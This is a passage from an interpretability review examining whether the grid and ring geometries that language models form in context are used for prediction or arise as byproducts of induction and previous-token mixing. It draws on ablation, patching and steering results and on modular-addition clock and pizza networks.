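where $h_i$ is the class mean of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which is what we would expect if the model first learned the structure and then used it. But both quantities change as the list grows, so the order in which they change is weak evidence that one causes the other.

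The paper also proves that if states minimise this energy without collapsing onto too few dimensions, their first two components are the two slowest waves on the graph. The measured components matched these waves with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 for the grid and 0.94 for a ring of ten words. But PCA also gives slow waves for almost any smooth arrangement, so even a match this precise doesn't show how the states became smooth.

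Another experiment in the paper suggests that a component's size is not a reliable guide to whether the model uses it. The researchers arranged the seven weekdays on a ring in scrambled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The ordinary calendar ring stayed in the first two components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, but with enough pairs, the model's predictions followed the scrambled ring.

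### One step of mixing draws the picture

Arditi (2026) offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Transformers move information between positions in a text through components called attention heads, some of which together form an induction circuit. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. First, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each state. An induction head then finds earlier places where the preceding word was "apple" and copies the word that stood there. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour, so this rule always gives a valid answer without needing a map.

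The previous-token heads could also produce the grid in the plot. They mix each word's state with the previous word's, and the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's state becomes its own vector plus roughly the average of its neighbours' vectors. Arditi tried this on sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed no structure in the raw vectors, but it showed a clear 4×4 grid after adding the neighbours' average to each vector once.

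We can work out why this happens on a ring of sixteen words, where the algebra is exact. Let $e_i$ be the random vector for word $i$. Mixing gives

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1}+e_{i+1}) .$$

Before mixing, the vectors are almost equally long and almost at right angles, so all fifteen components that remain after centring have nearly the same variance. The first two hold 2/15 of it, or 13%. Now take a wave that goes $k$ times round the ring. The average of its values at two neighbouring positions is $\cos(2\pi k/16)$ times its value at the position between them. Mixing therefore multiplies the wave by $1+\cos(2\pi k/16)$, and the variance along it becomes

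$$\lambda_k \propto \Big(1+\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16}\Big)^2 .$$

The variance is 3.70 for $k=1$, 2.91 for $k=2$, 1.91 for $k=3$ and 0 for $k=8$. The waves from $k=1$ to $k=7$ each come as a sine and a cosine, and the variances add up to 20. The slowest pair, $k=1$, therefore has $7.40/20$, or 37%, of the variance, and it places the sixteen words evenly on a circle. A second round of mixing squares the variances and raises that pair's share to 51%.

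In units where a random vector has length 1, the squared distance between two mixed states in the full space is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all words farther apart. Words on opposite sides of the ring are therefore no farther from each other than words three steps apart, although the plot puts them farthest apart. One round of mixing creates only local similarity, and the projection turns this into a picture of the whole ring. If the distances in a real network keep growing well beyond three steps, one round of mixing can't fully explain them.

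Arditi mentions two weaknesses in this model. One is that a real head doesn't add the neighbour's vector itself, but a transformed version of it. Suppose that the copies keep their length but have only a cosine of $a$ with the originals. The variances are then proportional to

$$1 + 2a\cos\frac{2\pi k}{16} + \cos^2\frac{2\pi k}{16} .$$

If $a$ is 0, the wave with the largest variance is $k=8$, which alternates between odd and even positions. A word then resembles the words two steps away, with which it shares a neighbour, but not its own neighbours, and the first component separates odd positions from even ones. A cosine of only 0.04 is enough to give the slow waves the largest variance again. So the explanation works with inexact copies, as long as they point at least slightly in the direction of the original word.

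The other weakness is that the grid should appear much earlier than it does, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text and the class means always come from a recent window. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) present a theory that may help explain the delay in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that heads spread their attention over all earlier occurrences of certain related words, such as a word's neighbours. The states then approach their final positions gradually, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of words read. Repeating the process from layer to layer favours slow waves, as the second round of mixing did on the ring. They don't derive the attention pattern, but they report that it accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

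There is also some direct evidence for mixing. When Arditi plotted single states instead of class means, the state for "math" lay between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word, both when that word was "plane" and when it was "egg".

### Removing the heads

To test the explanation, Arditi ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random text. This method comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Arditi then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero and measured accuracy, defined as the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours.

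| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still clear |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

Smaller ablations also greatly reduced accuracy, to about 0.60 without the top four induction heads and below 0.60 without the top two previous-token heads. Without induction heads, the model still improved as the text grew longer, but without previous-token heads it stopped improving.

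The third row is the most informative. The grid is still there, but accuracy has fallen by more than half, so the grid isn't enough for good predictions. Arditi concludes that the grid is a byproduct of the way the model solves the task. The ablation doesn't quite show this, because a network that used the grid to make predictions would also fail if we removed the heads that read it. The fourth row doesn't settle the question either. Previous-token heads supply the induction circuit as well as mixing the neighbours, so removing them would lower accuracy whether or not the grid had any effect.

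### Moving a word to another place on the grid

A more direct test is to leave the heads alone and change the coordinates. Park and colleagues had already done this in an appendix that Arditi's reply doesn't discuss. They changed only the first two principal components of the state of the last word in the text, setting them to the average for another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% when they changed nothing and 16% when they used a random vector. On the ring, the change raised the figure from 20% to 61%. Changing a third component as well raised the figures to 68% on the grid and 77% on the ring. Park and colleagues say that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

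These are large effects for two or three directions out of 4,096, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the grid is only a byproduct. But both sides could be right. The sixteen words differ most along the first two components, so changing those components makes the state for one word look like the state for another. An induction circuit would then copy whatever had followed the other word. On this reading, the model would use the coordinates to identify the current word, but it would not use the fact that neighbours have similar coordinates. Likewise, the model may use the ring of months only to identify the month in the question.

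One could test this by making the same change along two later components where the words have a similar spread but don't form a grid. If the coordinates only identify the word, that change should work about as well as the original one.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports an experiment that deleted the coordinates. Ransome ran it ten times with the same words in the same places, and combined the ten planes into a three-dimensional subspace that held 93.3% of their variation. Deleting this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Accuracy was 89.7% when a random three-dimensional subspace was deleted instead.

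Deleting a random subspace is a weak control because it removes, on average, only 3/4,096, or 0.07%, of a state's squared length. A better control would delete three other directions in which the words differ about as much. The experiment does show that the model depends on something in the plotted subspace, but that could again be the identity of the word.

Ransome also combined this ablation with Arditi's. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy was 28%, and deleting the subspace too brought it down to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help, although not the only part. (The post also describes Arditi as finding that the grid disappears without the induction heads. In Arditi's experiment it disappeared only without the previous-token heads.)

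Another of Ransome's results fits the mixing explanation well. When the same sixteen words had new places on the grid, the plane of the plot was almost unrelated to the original one. Mixing predicts this change because each word has different neighbours, whereas a fixed internal map with a slot for each position would have kept the same plane.

### Can the model use the grid for anything else?

A person who had learned the grid could also say which word lies two steps below "apple". *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of flexibility in four openly available models, three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

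The first experiment changed only the prompt's format. When the walk was part of the model's own answer, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting symbols came between the last word and the prediction, and the models did much worse. The geometry of the states was about equally good in both formats, and slightly better in the format where the models did worse.

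This shows that good geometry isn't sufficient, and we would also expect this result if the network were copying. An induction head matches the current word to its earlier occurrences. Once formatting symbols follow the walk, the current symbol is no longer a word on the grid, so this simple rule has no grid word to match.

In the other experiment, the models saw a walk followed by several examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two steps below the first. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results on the 4×4 grid were about 40%. For a one-step rule, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would already give 33%. That method fails for the two-step rule, because its pairs never appear in the walk. But the six examples use twelve of the sixteen words, and the question uses another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three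 would also be right a third of the time.

Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so they were able to learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the representations from the walk largely "inert". Part of the reason may be that the geometry fades, since words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. The models may therefore have lacked an accurate representation of the grid when they needed it, rather than having one and failing to use it.

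### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying can't be the full explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, in 100-word segments. When both graphs used the same sixteen words and made up equal shares of the text, the class means showed both structures, which the researchers describe as lying in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

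We can check this with the mixing model. If half of a word's predecessors come from each graph, its average state is

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(\text{average of ring neighbours}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{average of grid neighbours}) .$$

This blend still contains both graphs. If the words' places on the ring are unrelated to their places on the grid, the variance is about 2.1 along the slowest ring waves and about 1.9 along the slowest grid waves, compared with an average of about 1.1 over all directions. The two sets of waves are also nearly at right angles, as unrelated patterns over sixteen words usually are. So mixing over two graphs would also show both. The word "orthogonal" adds little here, because principal components are always at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues propose measuring the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' waves as a next step.

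Their energy measure doesn't support their account either. They divide the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the states, so lower values mean a better match to the graph. The energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew to 1,400 words, which is a worse match, although they report that the ring became clearly visible over the same range and that geometry and behaviour "move together". The rise is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076, so there was probably no measurable change. States unrelated to the graph would average about 1.07, and one full round of mixing on a ring of random vectors gives 0.40.

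The behavioural evidence has a similar problem. The model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, but a model that only copied links from the text would also need more for the grid, which has 24 links to the ring's 16. The researchers take the difference as a bias towards simpler structures that copying wouldn't show.

The interventions are the stronger part of the paper. The researchers prepared pairs of texts that ended in the same word, one from the grid and one from the ring, and measured how much the model favoured the word's grid neighbours over its ring neighbours. Then they replaced the final state of the ring text with that of the grid text. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the grid text's full preference, the effect was 0.60 after layer 16, 0.86 after layer 26 and 0.99 after layer 30.

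The last figure was almost inevitable because the model has 32 layers and predicts from the final state, so replacing that state near the end replaces almost everything that determines the answer. The patch also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring text, which the researchers take as evidence that the model was not repeating word pairs it had seen. But the grid text had almost certainly contained those pairs many times, and the state taken from it could already hold an answer copied from them.

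The steering experiment subtracted the average state for ring texts from the average for grid texts, and added the resulting vector to the states for new ring texts. At its natural size, the vector recovered only 0.087 of the difference in preference. At five times that size, it recovered 0.449. A random vector of equal length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed after shuffling the labels "grid" and "ring" recovered −0.006.

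The controls show that not just any large push, or any difference between two groups of texts, would have worked. So the model has a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of text and affects its predictions, but this direction needn't be a map. For example, a walk on a grid visits the four inner words twice as often as the corners, while a walk on a ring visits all words equally often. If the words kept their places from text to text, a vector that only favoured the inner words would raise the preference for grid neighbours somewhat. The researchers also found that one vector had much less effect on links absent from the text. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate in parallel.

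A better test of copying is to ask for a step that never occurred. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a hidden 4×4 grid in which each place had four words. At every step, the model saw one of that place's words at random. The test texts contained pairs of words that the model had never seen together, although their places were neighbours. The model still gave these words higher scores than words from non-neighbouring places, which a circuit that copies exact pairs can't do.

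A looser kind of copying could use the geometry. Words that share a place also share neighbours, so mixing gives them similar states. An attention head that matches similar words, instead of identical ones, would find the right successors. In that case the geometry would begin as a byproduct of mixing, and the network would then use it. Only an intervention on that similarity could confirm this.

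For the original grid, the evidence suggests that the model's accuracy comes mainly from copying, and that at least a large part of the picture comes from mixing. The model uses the coordinates in the plot, but no one has shown that it uses them as positions on a grid rather than as labels for words.

### A redefined week

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, replaced the random walk with a plain statement that, for example, the only valid order of the days is now Wednesday, Monday and so on. In eight models, they used RSA to compare the states at the end of the prompt with both the new order and the ordinary one. In the largest Gemma model, the RSA score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the ordinary week. States read at the day's own name still followed the ordinary week, so the result depends on the position at which the state is read.

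Across the eight models, ring quality had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the model correctly named the next day in the new order. This links the shape to behaviour, but larger models tend to have better rings and follow instructions better. David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlation isn't independent of size.

They then replaced the state of the day in the question with the state of another day. In every case, the largest Gemma model named the day that follows the replacement day, using the new order if the prompt had stated it and the ordinary week if not. A random vector of equal length produced that answer only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven days. When they put the replacement one position away from the day's name, the effect was also at chance from the middle layers on. These controls show that the model uses the day at that position and applies the order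 in the prompt, but not that it uses the ring. David and Fomin say that they haven't identified which geometric direction carries the effect.

Their behavioural results suggest that the model can't rotate the ring by an arbitrary amount. If it could, four steps should be about as easy as one. The model always named the next day correctly, but on questions of one to six steps it got only 57% right when it had to answer at once. It got all of them right when it wrote out each step.

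### The same circle with different algorithms

In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can go further and work out what a network does with a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant. In both, the vectors for the numbers usually formed a circle in the first two principal components. In the simplest case, number $a$ sits at

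$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa),$$

where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$.

The standard transformer adds the angles, as one would on a clock, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers. The other network takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum $a+b$, up to a reversal through the centre. The network therefore only needs to determine which slice of the disc contains the midpoint, which is why this is called the "pizza" algorithm. It would have trouble with opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on an ordinary clock face. Their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

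The two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ different scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

With the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the distance explains all the variation in the score and values near 1 mean it explains little. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard transformer. When the researchers kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

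So similar circles don't imply similar calculations, and a visible circle may contribute little to the network's accuracy. The network with constant attention had six circles, in two groups of three. The first group alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the second alone gave 16.7%. Guessing would give about 1.7%, so the second group's circles contain usable information, but the network hardly depends on them. The researchers suspect that this group helped early in training and then lost its role.

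Later work makes the algorithms look less distinct. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds that one simple formula describes the first-layer neurons well in several of these designs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from partial information about it. So whether the networks "do the same thing" depends on the level of description. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had established one step of the pizza algorithm only by checking every input, and sets out to explain how the neurons carry it out. A circle in a plot can't show whether two networks compute the answer in the same way, or how their neurons carry out each step.

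One method comes close to reading the algorithm from the plot. Kitouni and colleagues chose points all over the plane of the first two components of a network trained on modular addition, and fed each point back into the network as if it were a real state. Colouring the plane by the network's answers revealed the slices of the pizza. Because most of these points don't belong to any input, the method can distinguish a map from a set of labels. One could test the grid of words in the same way, by placing states at points between two words and checking whether the predictions change smoothly with position.

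### When an intervention misleads

A successful intervention can also give a false result. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how patching a single direction can change the output even though the network never uses that direction in normal operation.

A small example shows the mechanism. Let $u$ and $w$ be two directions at right angles. The state is $x = fu$, where the feature $f$ is 1 or −1, but no later layer reads $u$. Later layers do read $w$, along which the states never vary. Now patch the direction halfway between them, $v = (u+w)/\sqrt2$, with its value from an input where the feature is $f'$. The new state is

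$$x + \frac{f'-f}{\sqrt2}\,v = \frac{f+f'}{2}\,u + \frac{f'-f}{2}\,w .$$

If $f$ is 1 and $f'$ is −1, the result is $-w$. The patch has opened a path that real inputs never use, but the output changes in step with the feature, so $v$ wrongly appears to be where the network stores and reads $f$.

The solution in this example is to remove the part of $v$ that has no effect on later layers and patch only the rest. The rest is $w$, which has the same value for both inputs, so the patch no longer has an effect. Patching a direction that the network uses would still have an effect after this removal.

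Principal components are less exposed to this problem than directions chosen for their effect on the output, because they lie in the space that the states span and so can't include a direction without any variation, such as $w$. But changing only two components still creates a hybrid, with the first two coordinates of one word and the rest of another. Steering at five times the natural size is riskier, since the state may end up far from any that the network produces by itself. It helps to report the effect at natural size too, and to check that the altered states stay within the range of real ones.

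Ablations can overstate or understate a part's importance. Setting a head's output to zero also removes its constant contribution, which may disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive because it keeps that contribution. A small effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, because another part may carry the same information.

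Ablation experiments therefore need random heads as a control, and the results aren't always as favourable as in Arditi's experiment. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) studied networks that infer the order of items, and identified heads that seemed to read the relevant facts from the text. In one group of models, removing two of these heads hurt performance on a test of in-context learning about as much as removing two random heads. The paper suggests that the reasoning in those models is spread over many heads, which removing only the identified heads would not have shown.
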